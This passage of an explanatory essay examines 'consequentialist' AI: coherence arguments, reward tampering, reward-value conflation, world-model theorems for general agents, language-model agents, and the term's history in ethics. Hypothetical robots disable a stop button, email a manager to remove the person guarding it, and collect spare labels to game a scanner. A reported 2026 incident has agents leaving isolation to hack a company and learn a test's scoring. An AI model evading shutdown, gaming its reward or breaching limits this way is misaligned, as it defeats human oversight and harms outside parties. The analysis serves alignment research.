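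The construction needs one refinement if the agent adds up its score over time. Suppose a robot scores 1 point per twitch and twitches once per step until its battery dies after 10 steps, for a total of 10. Spending one step recharging would let it twitch for another 50 steps, so a maximizer would recharge. To make pure twitching optimal, every step from the first departure from the policy onward has to score 0. Recharging then gives a total of at most 9. A robot that merely twitches is therefore different from one that wants as much twitching as possible, which would have a reason to protect its power supply.

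Shah's result shows that mathematics alone can't establish that an agent with consistent preferences will resist being switched off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. The result doesn't show that future AI will lack goals, or that all consistent preferences are equally likely to arise. For example, training can't produce a policy that assigned a random response to each history, because the table it would need is too large to fit in the physical universe.

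Yudkowsky replied that Shah had missed how the argument works. Reinforcement learning usually bases reward on later results, so training removes strategies that go in circles, along with any preference for histories full of circular trades. Another commenter answered that this adds a premise, because the argument has to give a reason why the agent cares about outcomes before showing that caring about outcomes leads to danger. Training can supply that reason, but how fully depends on the reward. An agent rewarded only at the end of a chess game will learn to steer towards wins, but one that loses points for using a corridor will learn to avoid it, and the same training will not remove that preference.

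### World, signal and critic

A planner that cares about results could have at least three different goals. It might care about the state of the world, such as whether it has delivered a parcel. It might care about the reward signal, the number it receives when a sensor registers a delivery. Or it might favour whatever its critic, the network that estimates future return, rates highly. In ordinary training these goals coincide, because delivering a parcel triggers the sensor and the critic learns to predict the reward.

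The predicted rewards and value estimates that guide MuZero's search don't refer directly to parcels, and neither do the ones that train Dreamer's actor.

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, proposed a way to make an agent care about the world in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), and discussed it again in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He was concerned about *self-delusion*, where an agent alters its own observations so that they look like success. People mostly avoid this, he suggests, because they judge the world through a mental model. When he watches a film, what he sees updates his model of a make-believe world and not his model of the real one. An AI could similarly infer a model of its environment and apply its utility function to that:

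u(h, z)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and z is the history of the model's internal states. If the robot puts a photograph of a parcel in front of its camera, h contains images of a parcel. But a good model would infer that the camera is pointed at a photograph, so z would represent no actual parcel and the robot would gain nothing from the trick.

Hibbard's utility function takes whole histories as input but is meant to make the agent care about the real world, so a utility function's inputs don't determine what the agent cares about. His proposal also needs a model that represents the parcel, and a value-equivalent model may not represent it.

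In a 2021 paper, Tom Everitt and colleagues use the term *reward tampering* for an agent's interference with the process that produces its reward. The agent might change the reward function or feed it false information. To remove the incentive to change the function, they suggest that the agent evaluate predicted futures with its current one. Suppose the robot could rewrite its code so that every step gives a reward of 100. If it counted the rewards it would receive, it would favor the rewrite, but its current function would give a future with no parcels a score of zero. This doesn't help against false information, because the current function would still reward the photograph. To address that, they discuss basing the agent's reward on its beliefs about the world, which is close to Hibbard's idea.

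### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

Reward and value can also get mixed up before the agent begins to train. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that assign reward to useful steps as if they were goals. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, an AI assistant might conclude that she likes their taste, when she only wants to be healthy. The assistant would then cook more vegetables instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

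Let r be the true reward, V* the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ the reward the agent trains on. Then r̂ conflates reward with value to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and starting point,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

Marklund and colleagues show in a three-state example that even a small β can be disastrous. A robot waiting in a lobby for a lift illustrates the same structure. At each step, the lift has a 1 percent chance of arriving. The robot loses 1 point when it gets in, gains 100 for delivering a parcel upstairs on the next step, and then returns to the lobby, where it earns nothing. It can also stay in the lift for any number of steps, losing 1 point at each.

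Making deliveries earns about 0.97 points per step on average, and staying in the lift earns −1. But being in the lift has a *value* about 97 points higher than being in the lobby, because a delivery is one step away. If β is 0.05 and the lobby counts as 0, the mistaken reward gives about 3.9 points for every step in the lift, compared with an average of about 1.0 for making deliveries. A perfect planner therefore stays in the lift for ever and never delivers anything. In this example, any β above about 0.02 has the same effect.

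The problem arises when an agent can reach the real goal only rarely but can repeat a step towards it at will. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from people's choices climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Similarly, if people want an agent to shut down and its reward function also gives reward for progress towards shutting down, the agent may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

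Conflation can come from a wrong assumption about human choices. A common method shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes they prefer the one with more reward. In Van Roy's example, a robot is looking for treasure and both clips end before it gets there. The reward in each is 0, yet people will choose the clip in which the robot moves closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips last only one step and people judge them by where they lead, the method learns the value function itself, so β is 1. Van Roy describes a remedy that learns reward and value as separate functions and scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state.

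The reward here includes the human's expectation of value, not the estimate from the agent's own critic. A normal planner counts its critic's estimate only once, at the end of its plan, so the estimate gives it no reason to stop halfway. The critic causes a different problem when it is wrong about something new.

### A case where the three disagree

Suppose the warehouse robot's reward comes from a scanner that pays 3 for every parcel label it reads. During training, each large parcel came in a red box with one label. The robot now has three options, each of which takes the same time:

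| Option | Parcels delivered | Reward from the scanner | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large parcel in a grey bag, with one label | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A sheet of four spare labels | 0 | 12 | 0.5 |
| An empty red box with no label | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A robot that values delivering parcels takes the grey bag, while one that values the reward signal takes the sheet of labels. A robot that follows its critic takes the red box, because the critic learned that red boxes come before rewards and was not trained on the other two items.

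How far the robot searches can change its choice. If its search stops when the item is in its gripper, it relies on the critic's estimate and chooses the red box. If it searches one step further and predicts the scan correctly, it uses the predicted rewards instead and chooses the sheet of labels. A longer search never leads this robot to choose the parcel, because its objective doesn't refer to parcels.

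Further training has the same limitation. After a few trips with an empty red box, the critic would lower its estimate for the box to 0. If the robot tried the sheet of labels, the critic would raise its estimate for the labels towards 12. Training moves the critic's estimates towards what the scanner records, and nothing in the reward corrects the scanner's errors. An agent that has never tried the labels may go on delivering parcels for years, so we can't tell from its record whether it would prefer the labels if it thought of them.

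### Finding out what an agent is steering towards

By Shah's construction, some preference fits any record of behaviour, so an experimenter has to name the candidate goals in advance and test them in situations where they predict different choices. Here are three such tests for the robot:

| Change | If it cares about parcels | If it cares about the signal | If it follows its critic |
|---|---|---|---|
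| Someone switches off the scanner in plain view | It still fetches the grey bag | It has no reason to fetch anything | It still takes the red box, unless the critic has learned what a dead scanner means |
| Someone empties the grey bag but leaves the label on | It ignores the bag | The bag is still worth 3 | It depends on how the critic rates a light bag |
| An engineer raises the critic's output for blue boxes | It ignores blue boxes | It ignores them if its search reaches the scan | It starts collecting blue boxes |

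A choice can also reflect a false belief. A robot that picks an empty, labelled bag may want parcels and think that the bag contains one. The experimenter should let the robot lift the bag first and check that its model predicts the right weight. If the robot knows the bag is empty and still prefers the bag to an unlabelled parcel, it isn't trying to deliver parcels.

Changing the critic affects an agent's choices only if the agent uses the critic when choosing. Dreamer's trained actor doesn't, so the change would have no effect until training resumed. If the actor keeps fetching parcels after the scanner is off, it could be because it cares about parcels or because its weights still produce behavior that used to be rewarded. Moving the parcels to places it has never seen would help distinguish these explanations, though a well-trained habit might also work in many new places.

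The experimenter could test whether the robot has preferences about more than the future by offering it two plans that end in the same state. In one, the robot disables its stop button for ten steps, gets the parcel sooner, and repairs the button before anyone needs it. In the other, it leaves the button alone and takes longer to get the parcel, but both runs end at the same fixed time. A robot that cares only about the final state has no reason to prefer either plan, so a slight bonus for a tidier shelf at the end of the first should be enough to make it disable the button. A robot that also cares about people staying in control should refuse the bonus, even in trials where its model predicts no penalty. Somebody would also have to press the button in some of the trials, at moments the robot can't predict, to learn whether it would stop.

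## What changes when an agent works across many domains

The warehouse robot could plan to push a person away from the stop button because its model covered people. Suppose the designers forbid pushing, but the robot can also send email and its model covers the effects of doing so. It could email the shift manager to say that the person at the button can go home. Sending the message takes one step, and with nobody left to stop the robot, going right is then worth 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, compared with 2 for the small parcel. The rule against pushing doesn't block this plan, because the robot gets the person sent home through a staffing change.

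Alignment writers worry about agents that can follow such chains from one domain into another, as in Yudkowsky's example of a chess move that ends with a trip to buy milk. The agent has to forecast each step. The robot, for example, has to predict that the manager will believe the message, that the person will leave, and that an unattended button will stop nothing. If its model lacks any of these predictions, it won't find the plan. Rules also protect less against an agent that works across many domains, because a way around a rule may lie in another domain and look nothing like the plan the rule forbids.

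An algorithm can work in many domains without producing an agent that does. A company could use one training method to make a robot that fetches parcels and a separate program that writes email. Neither could find the plan above, because the robot would have no information about email and the program would have none about stop buttons. A single agent with both skills might still fail to find the plan if it used each skill only when asked.

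### Dreamer's record across tasks

Hafner's team ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. In Minecraft, every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps of play, without learning from human recordings. The algorithm was unusually broad, but the team trained a separate agent for each task, so the agent that plays Pong has a world model only of Pong.

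Dreamer 4 is a broader agent. Hafner and colleagues trained one network on 20 Minecraft tasks, with a reward for completing each one. It made each item up to the stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of episodes, but its success rate fell steeply after that, to 0.7 percent for diamonds. An earlier OpenAI agent that learned from about 100 times as much data rarely got further than making sticks, which it did in 53 percent of episodes. (The diamond results for the two Dreamers aren't comparable. DreamerV3's counts agents that found a diamond at any time in training, while Dreamer 4's counts single episodes, by an agent that had never played the real game.)

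However, the researchers' fixed series of prompts, not the agent, connects one item to the next.

Its world model carries knowledge between settings better than this suggests. Minecraft has an ordinary landscape of forests and oceans, a dimension full of lava, and a dimension of yellow blocks and black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three, but included the players' key presses only for the ordinary landscape. When they tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the other two, it achieved 76 and 80 percent, on two measures of image accuracy, of the improvement that a model gets from seeing every key press. So the model had learned something general about what the controls do, even though the policy didn't use that knowledge to connect tasks.

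| | What the tasks share | What connects one task to the next |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | The algorithm and its settings | Nothing, since each task has its own agent |
| Dreamer 4 | One network for 20 tasks in one game | A series of prompts that the researchers wrote |
| A language-model agent | One network trained on text from many domains | Often the agent's own written plan |

Some newer designs make it harder to separate the model from the agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes world-action models, in which predicting the world, simulating interactions and generating actions are not clearly distinct. If one network produces both the forecast and the action, an observer can't assume that the forecast came first or that the action depends on it.

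### The theorem that general agents contain world models

A model that tracks the value of only one task can leave out anything that doesn't affect that task, such as a broken vase. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent can't leave out nearly as much if it is good at enough different goals. They make three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
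- A goal is a series of subgoals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer a choice, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.
- The agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns one action. Nothing in the theorem depends on how somebody trained it or what its network looks like.

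The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to satisfy a *regret bound*, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best agent achieves the goal)

This must hold for every goal of depth n or less. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent's chance of achieving each of these goals is at least 90 percent of the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

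|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) gives the same accuracy if that guarantee holds up to a depth of 901. Together, the estimates for all states and actions make up a world model.

The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the warehouse robot's gripper picks up a parcel on 70 percent of tries, and an observer wants to learn this rate. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by turning left and then succeeding on at most r of its next ten tries, or by turning right and then succeeding on more than r. The robot's first turn commits it to one bet.

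When r is 6, the robot should turn right, because it has a 65 percent chance of more than six successes. When r is 7, it should turn left, because it has a 62 percent chance of at most seven. The observer sees the robot switch between 6 and 7 and concludes that the gripper works between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. More tries would narrow the range. A robot that fell short of the best chance by up to a third would still have to switch at the same place, because a wrong turn would lower its chance by more than a third.

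This result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, which Richens and colleagues call *myopic*. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices reveal no useful limits on any of the probabilities. To reach a certain state at the next step, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead there. If one way of gripping works 70 percent of the time and another 40 percent, it picks the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 7 and 4 percent.

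The researchers tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Training some agents on longer records of random behaviour let them handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound. The average error of the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. Good average performance was therefore enough for the method to work in this small environment, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

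### A model that nobody has to use

The theorem limits when a model that tracks only value is enough. In the example of the two routes to the shelf, suppose somebody replaces the vase after each trip, so that every state stays reachable. A robot that only has to reach the shelf can treat the routes as the same. If it must also be able to reach the shelf with the vase whole or broken, as instructed, it has to take different routes for the two goals.

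Rare side effects can still go undetected. If the vase breaks on only 1 percent of right-hand trips, the formula allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points at a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, so the robot's choices could be consistent with a model in which the vase never breaks.

The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. Suppose a planner worked out the right action for every history and goal, wrote them all in a table and was then switched off. An observer could recover the gripper's success rate from the robot's bets in the table, although the table makes no forecasts. By the Arbital definition, the table would be the product of a consequentialist but not a consequentialist itself.

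No real agent could store the complete table. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that did well across so many goals would presumably work out many of its answers from something more compact than a table. This makes internal forecasting more plausible, but it is an argument about storage space and not part of the proof, which uses only a small subset of the goals.

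Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a warning light and a stopped conveyor always occur together. A robot can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the light stops the conveyor or the conveyor triggers the light. But if somebody unplugs the light, the robot needs to know which is true to predict whether the conveyor will still stop. An agent that moves between domains may need this additional causal knowledge.

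### Objections to the theorem

The main published objection is that no realistic agent is good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal misses the bound on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Small shortfalls can compound over a long task. An agent with 99 percent of the best possible chance of success at each stage has only about 37 percent of the best possible chance over a hundred stages.

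This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes a maximum goal depth. But Richens and colleagues also say that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can achieve deep enough goals. For the agents that Lu and colleagues consider, the failure rate can't stay fixed while goal depth grows without limit.

Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time, meaning one action in one state and its result. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices must closely reflect the transition's true probability. In a test at a depth of 100, their formula limited the error to 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the formula of Richens and colleagues. However, the tester must know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to select which transitions pass.

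In one illustration, an agent plans routes through a maze of 625 states, using a model it built from limited experience. When a key and a door were at places where the model had passed the check, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When a pen and paper were at places where the model had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. The same planner did well or badly depending on which parts of the maze the agent knew. A broad agent would probably be uneven in the same way, and a plan that crosses several domains depends on the weakest part of the model it uses.

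Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which its poor choices look competent. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the agent has a bad model or plans badly with a good one.

Others object to the goals in the proof. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find them unnatural, and instead ask how much the best policy for a single reward function reveals about the environment. With n states and m actions, they show that it reveals exactly

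n × log₂ m bits

if all environments are equally likely beforehand. Their argument is that each of the mⁿ possible policies is the best one in an equal share of environments, so learning which policy is best rules out all the other shares. An environment the size of the one with the vase has five states and two actions, so the best policy reveals 5 bits, one for each choice between two actions. A complete description of the environment would need 40 separate probabilities. This helps explain why an agent can master one game with a very incomplete model. However, it measures only what the policy reveals, and MuZero or Dreamer may store much more.

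Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. He also finds that, for the goals used in the proof, a robot can do as well as possible by choosing the right first action and then moving at random, because it has unlimited time to get back for each try. It only needs to work out which option is more likely to succeed, and it might achieve the goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes suggests that the result might no longer hold if agents also had to be quick. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* reaches a similar conclusion for agents with a partial view, about a model of what the agent will observe, provided that the environment restarts from time to time.

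So the goals that reveal the model require an agent to judge probabilities well but to do hardly any route planning. An agent could pass every test in the proof and still be unable to find the email plan.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It usually has no separate world model or search procedure. The model reads what has happened so far and writes text, some of which runs as commands. Because the model learned from text on almost every subject, one network contains information about chess prizes, rental cars and supermarkets, and it can write out the whole plan for getting milk.

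Suppose an agent predicts in its written plan that deleting a file would break a program, and then leaves the file alone. If the prediction led to the choice, the agent meets Yudkowsky's definition in this case, even though nobody built a planner into it. But the network may have selected the action before it produced the reason. To test this, researchers could edit the written prediction and see whether the action changes, much as they changed the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

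These agents can now complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May 2026 it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

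Soares would count this as evidence of wanting in his behavioural sense. It is fairly good evidence that the agents can recover from mistakes, because an agent that repeated a fixed series of commands would rarely complete hours of varied work. But a time horizon measures only whether the agents succeeded, so it can't show whether they compared possible outcomes or applied many learned habits for dealing with errors.

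A long time horizon also doesn't mean that the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies. The theorem requires a minimum level of success at every goal, while the horizon is based on average success over a set of tasks, mostly in software. Lu and colleagues' account seems closer to the truth for these agents, which may have accurate models of the programming tools they use constantly and poor models of much else.

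An incident in July 2026 gives more direct evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, not stealing the answers.

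The agents seem to have pursued an outcome across domains. They started with a test, turned to how it was scored, and ended up attacking a real company to learn more about the scoring. They also got around the isolation that should have prevented this. If they were aiming for a better score, their goal was closer to the reward signal than to the task the signal was meant to measure.

Other explanations are possible. The agents were in a hacking test, so breaking into systems was close to what they had been asked to do. Some may have joined because messages from other agents suggested it, without forecasting where the attack would lead. About 500 didn't join. Rerunning the test in a sealed simulation, with the scoring rules available to every agent from the start, would help distinguish these explanations. If the agents attacked to learn how the scoring worked, most should no longer have a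 reason to, but the attacks should continue if they were following a habit or each other.

### Imitation or training on success

People constantly write about goals, obstacles and ways around them, so language-model agents could have learned to pursue outcomes by imitating that writing. They could also have learned this through reinforcement learning on task success, which Byrnes expects to be the source of ruthlessness.

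The explanations predict different behaviour. An agent that mainly imitates people should take the kinds of shortcuts people take and hold back where most people would. An agent shaped more by reinforcement learning should pay close attention to whatever determined its reward and use loopholes that hardly anyone has written about. The interest in the scoring program fits the second description somewhat better. But imitation could also explain it, since students try to find out how examiners mark, and hackers have written a great deal about breaking into systems to see how they work. One incident can't show how much each kind of training contributed.

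Dreamer 4 allows a cleaner comparison, because Hafner and colleagues tested the same agent before and after reinforcement learning. Imitating recorded players had already taught the agent to pursue the items that are hardest to get. Reinforcement learning then made it faster and more successful. It helped most with those items, because selecting for success made the agent better at completing the longer chains of steps they require.

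Language models may follow the same pattern, but Dreamer 4 was rewarded for getting items the researchers wanted it to get, and it could affect nothing outside the game. Arbital lists imitating people among the proposals for avoiding the dangers of consequentialism, and warns that such proposals may make an AI less useful. Training an imitator on task success recovers some of that usefulness, but it does so by selecting actions for their results, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

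## How this differs from consequentialism in ethics

A warning about consequentialist AI concerns how the AI plans, though readers who know the word from moral philosophy might take it as a claim about the AI's morals. An agent can plan without accepting any theory on which good consequences make an act right, and people who accept such a theory don't have to forecast outcomes constantly. The two senses are historically connected, however, and an old dispute in moral philosophy becomes a practical problem when engineers try to write a rule such as "don't lie" into a reward function.

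### The word before alignment

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe coined the term "consequentialism" in her 1958 paper "Modern Moral Philosophy". According to *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe* (Sandis, 2020), she meant it as an insult, but the view's main supporters soon adopted the term with pride.

Anscombe described consequentialism much as philosophers do now, as the belief that the right action is the one with the best possible consequences, but her choice of targets was strange. She exempted the utilitarian John Stuart Mill because she thought he would never calculate the results of a particular murder or theft. She included W. D. Ross, who is best known for holding that acts can be wrong whatever their results, because he allowed that the national interest might outweigh the wrong of condemning an innocent person. Sandis cites Mary Geach's explanation that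 Ross denied that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, but accepted that good enough consequences could justify any act.

Anscombe traced the change to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held people as responsible for the consequences they foresee as for those they intend. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* quotes the sentence in which she names consequentialism and gives this view as its difference from older utilitarianism. A planner that maximizes return also treats foreseen and intended consequences alike. If the warehouse robot loses a point for every broken vase, it loses as much for a vase it knocks over on its way to the shelf as for one it breaks in order to get past.

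The economist Peter Hammond turned consequentialism into an axiom of decision theory in 1988. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he credits the word to Anscombe and restates his results. He represents a decision problem as a tree of choices and chance events, with a consequence at the end of every branch, and makes three main assumptions about an agent's choices:

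- The agent has a rule that picks at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every possible finite tree.
- The rule recommends the same thing at a later choice point whether one treats that point as part of the original tree or as the start of a new one.
- If two trees make the same consequences available, the agent's choices lead to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees branch. (This is the consequentialist axiom.)

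Hammond proves that such an agent acts as if it ranked all prospects in a single order, and that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, never reverses their order. If small changes in the odds also never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent acts as if it maximized expected utility.

Grilo (2026) summarised Hammond's 1988 theorems in a post titled *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. A reader objected that the theorems show only how someone could describe an agent's behaviour, not how the agent should make its decisions, and Grilo agreed. If an agent accepts either of two options, Hammond's result doesn't distinguish whether it considers them equally good or can't compare them. His axioms could therefore hold for a table of stored actions that makes no forecasts, which Yudkowsky's Arbital definition would exclude.

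### Did Yudkowsky coin the alignment sense?

Some forum readers believe Yudkowsky borrowed the term "consequentialism" from ethics. One of them suggested that he applied a word for how people should choose, by analogy, to how some minds do choose. The earliest example they found was his November 2007 post *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*.

Yudkowsky's post about squirrels describes how a male that eats a nut today may have more offspring next year, because digesting the nut adds body fat, which helps him survive the winter and mate. Squirrels can't imagine that chain, but natural selection still favors traits that actually led to offspring, and it has produced brains that learn from more immediate signals such as calories. Yudkowsky contrasts this reinforcement learning with imagining consequences, because a brain that could accurately foresee the results wouldn't need to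 wait for them.

Yudkowsky gives chimpanzees as an example of animals that can do some consequentialist reasoning. Researchers locked food in a transparent box, put the key in another transparent box, and so on to form a chain of five boxes. A second chain did not lead to food. Chimpanzees could learn to pick the key that started the right chain, which Yudkowsky calls "consequentialist reasoning, backward chaining from goal to action". He knew of no species outside the primates that could do this, though a commenter suggested whales, dolphins, crows and octopuses.

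In a follow-up, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines a creature that cares only about passing on its genes. It would eat because it knew that starving animals don't reproduce, and would give up sweets if they became harmful. Grandmothers of this kind would babysit until they became a burden, then kill themselves. He calls such a creature a pure reproductive consequentialist and is glad that people aren't like that, so his use of the term doesn't imply moral approval.

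Yudkowsky did not invent the descriptive sense of "consequentialist", which psychologists were already using. *Risk as feelings* (2001) calls nearly all theories of choice under risk of the time "cognitive and consequentialist", because they assume that people decide by judging how likely and how desirable each outcome is and combining the two. That is very close to Yudkowsky's definition, six years before his posts. *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) had classed some human reasoning and choices as "nonconsequential". Yudkowsky may still have been the first to call a mind "a consequentialist" in this way, and he did a great deal to spread the usage in alignment.

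In 2007 Yudkowsky set consequentialist reasoning against reinforcement learning, which Byrnes's broader use of the word includes.

### Three uses in one community

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, often meet the word in both its ethical and its alignment sense. A post on their forum, *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things*, separates three uses:

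- *Ethical consequentialism* is the moral theory.
- *Decision consequentialism* means weighing up possible actions and picking the one with the highest expected utility, whatever the utility function happens to be. The post attributes this use to Yudkowsky.
- *Explicit consequence analysis* is the habit of making choices with the help of written-out probabilities and values, as a charity evaluator might.

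According to the post, some people who accept the moral theory are unhappy because they mistake it for a way of making decisions. They conclude that they must calculate all the time, and feel guilty about rest or friendship. The post quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin as saying that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress with the public good in mind.

A commenter added another technical use, from the study of choices over time, in which a consequentialist rule depends only on the choices and payoffs still to come. Suppose someone would most like to try an addictive drug once and stop, but knows that after one dose they will prefer to continue. If they take the drug and then stop because that was the plan, they are "resolute" and therefore not consequentialist in this sense. If keeping a resolution matters, Hammond would count whether the person kept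 it among the consequences, which would make such a person consequentialist again. This approach causes problems when philosophers apply it to morality as a whole.

### A standard for acts and a way of choosing them

Moral philosophers distinguish a *standard of rightness*, which determines whether an act was right, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing what to do. In 1971, R. Eugene Bales used this distinction to defend utilitarianism against the complaint that nobody has time to calculate. He argued that the theory could be correct about what makes acts right even if people ought to decide by some other method. In 1984, Peter Railton named the two positions. *Objective consequentialism* says that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, and *subjective consequentialism* says that people should try to work out which act that is and then do it.

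A consequentialist standard for judging acts need not be the best method for choosing them. Suppose a doctor has to give bad news to 100 patients a year. Lying would help two of them by 10 units of well-being each and harm each of the others by 5. If she decided case by case, she would lie to those two but also to ten of the others, for a total of 20 − 50 = −30. If she never lied, the total would be 0. She does more good by following the rule of never lying, even though by the objective standard she acts wrongly towards two patients a year.

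Once she has the rule, this doctor can be a consequentialist in ethics without forecasting outcomes at the bedside. If she chose the rule by comparing the expected outcomes of different policies, she did her consequentialist cognition in advance. This is similar to background planning in Dreamer, which happens during training, before the actor is used. If she follows the rule because she grew up honest, she may never have done any consequentialist cognition.

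The reverse case is more familiar in alignment. A paperclip maximizer constantly predicts the outcomes of its actions but has no beliefs about what anyone ought to do. It isn't even an *ethical egoist*, because ethical egoism is the moral belief that everyone ought to do whatever is best for themselves.

| | Chooses by forecasting outcomes | Acts without forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Judges right and wrong by consequences | A health minister comparing vaccination programmes | The doctor, keeping to her rule |
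| Judges right and wrong in another way | Someone who thinks lying is always wrong, comparing train routes | The same person, telling the truth without a second thought |
| Makes no moral judgements | A paperclip maximizer | A spider weaving a web |

Railton's subjective consequentialism is closest to the alignment sense, since it describes a way of choosing. But it prescribes that way of choosing as a means to good outcomes, while Yudkowsky's definition only describes a system that chooses that way to get whatever outcomes it prefers. A commenter on the forum post thought the ethical distinction roughly matched the difference between the moral theory and explicit analysis. The poster agreed but pointed out that the theory doesn't give a complete procedure, because it doesn't specify how long to deliberate or which decisions to deliberate about. Engineers have to settle both when they design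 a planner, for example by fixing how many simulations MuZero runs per move.

### Turning other moral theories into rankings

Philosophers can often take a theory that seems opposed to consequentialism, such as one that forbids lying, and build a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts by changing how it ranks outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the theory that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks any outcome in which the agent keeps the commandments above any in which the agent breaks one, and requires people to produce the highest-ranked outcome available. Theft is wrong under both theories, which differ only in their explanation of why.

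The method depends on defining outcomes broadly. Older utilitarians counted only what an act causes. Under the broader definition, the outcome of breaking a promise includes the fact that someone broke a promise, so a ranking can place that outcome lower because of the act itself.

Counting broken promises as bad doesn't handle every case. Most people think it would be wrong for Abe to break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. Consequentializers therefore let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ranks the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs above the reverse.

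Permission is harder to capture than prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone in moderate pain who owns two painkillers and needs both because he has built up a tolerance. Two strangers in the same pain need only one each. Giving the pills away would relieve twice as much pain, but most people think he may keep them. One theory handles this with two rankings. The first counts only other people's welfare, and the second counts everyone's but gives his own ten times the weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on both. Giving the pills away wins on the first ranking by 2 to 0, and keeping them wins on the second by 10 to 2, so he may do either. An agent that maximizes a single return has no equivalent. Unless its designers make two options tie, it will treat one of them as the thing to do.

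If every moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart, calling a theory consequentialist might be uninformative. Conversely, a theory of duties can include consequentialism by making "produce the best outcome" the only duty. Hammond concedes that consequentialism becomes a tautology once anything can count as a consequence. He thinks it regains its meaning when someone specifies which consequences are relevant, and he would rather argue about which ones those should be. The economist Amartya Sen, whom he quotes, agrees that a broad notion of consequences is useful but thinks that judging an act by its consequences would still differ from judging it by rules that take consequences into account.

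Shah's argument that every behaviour maximizes some utility function has the same structure, and the remedy is similar. Calling an AI consequentialist is informative only if the speaker limits what the AI's preferences can be about. Yudkowsky's definition has some further content because it also requires the AI to make forecasts, and a philosopher can't make a machine forecast by redescribing its behaviour.

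### A price on lying and a ban on lying

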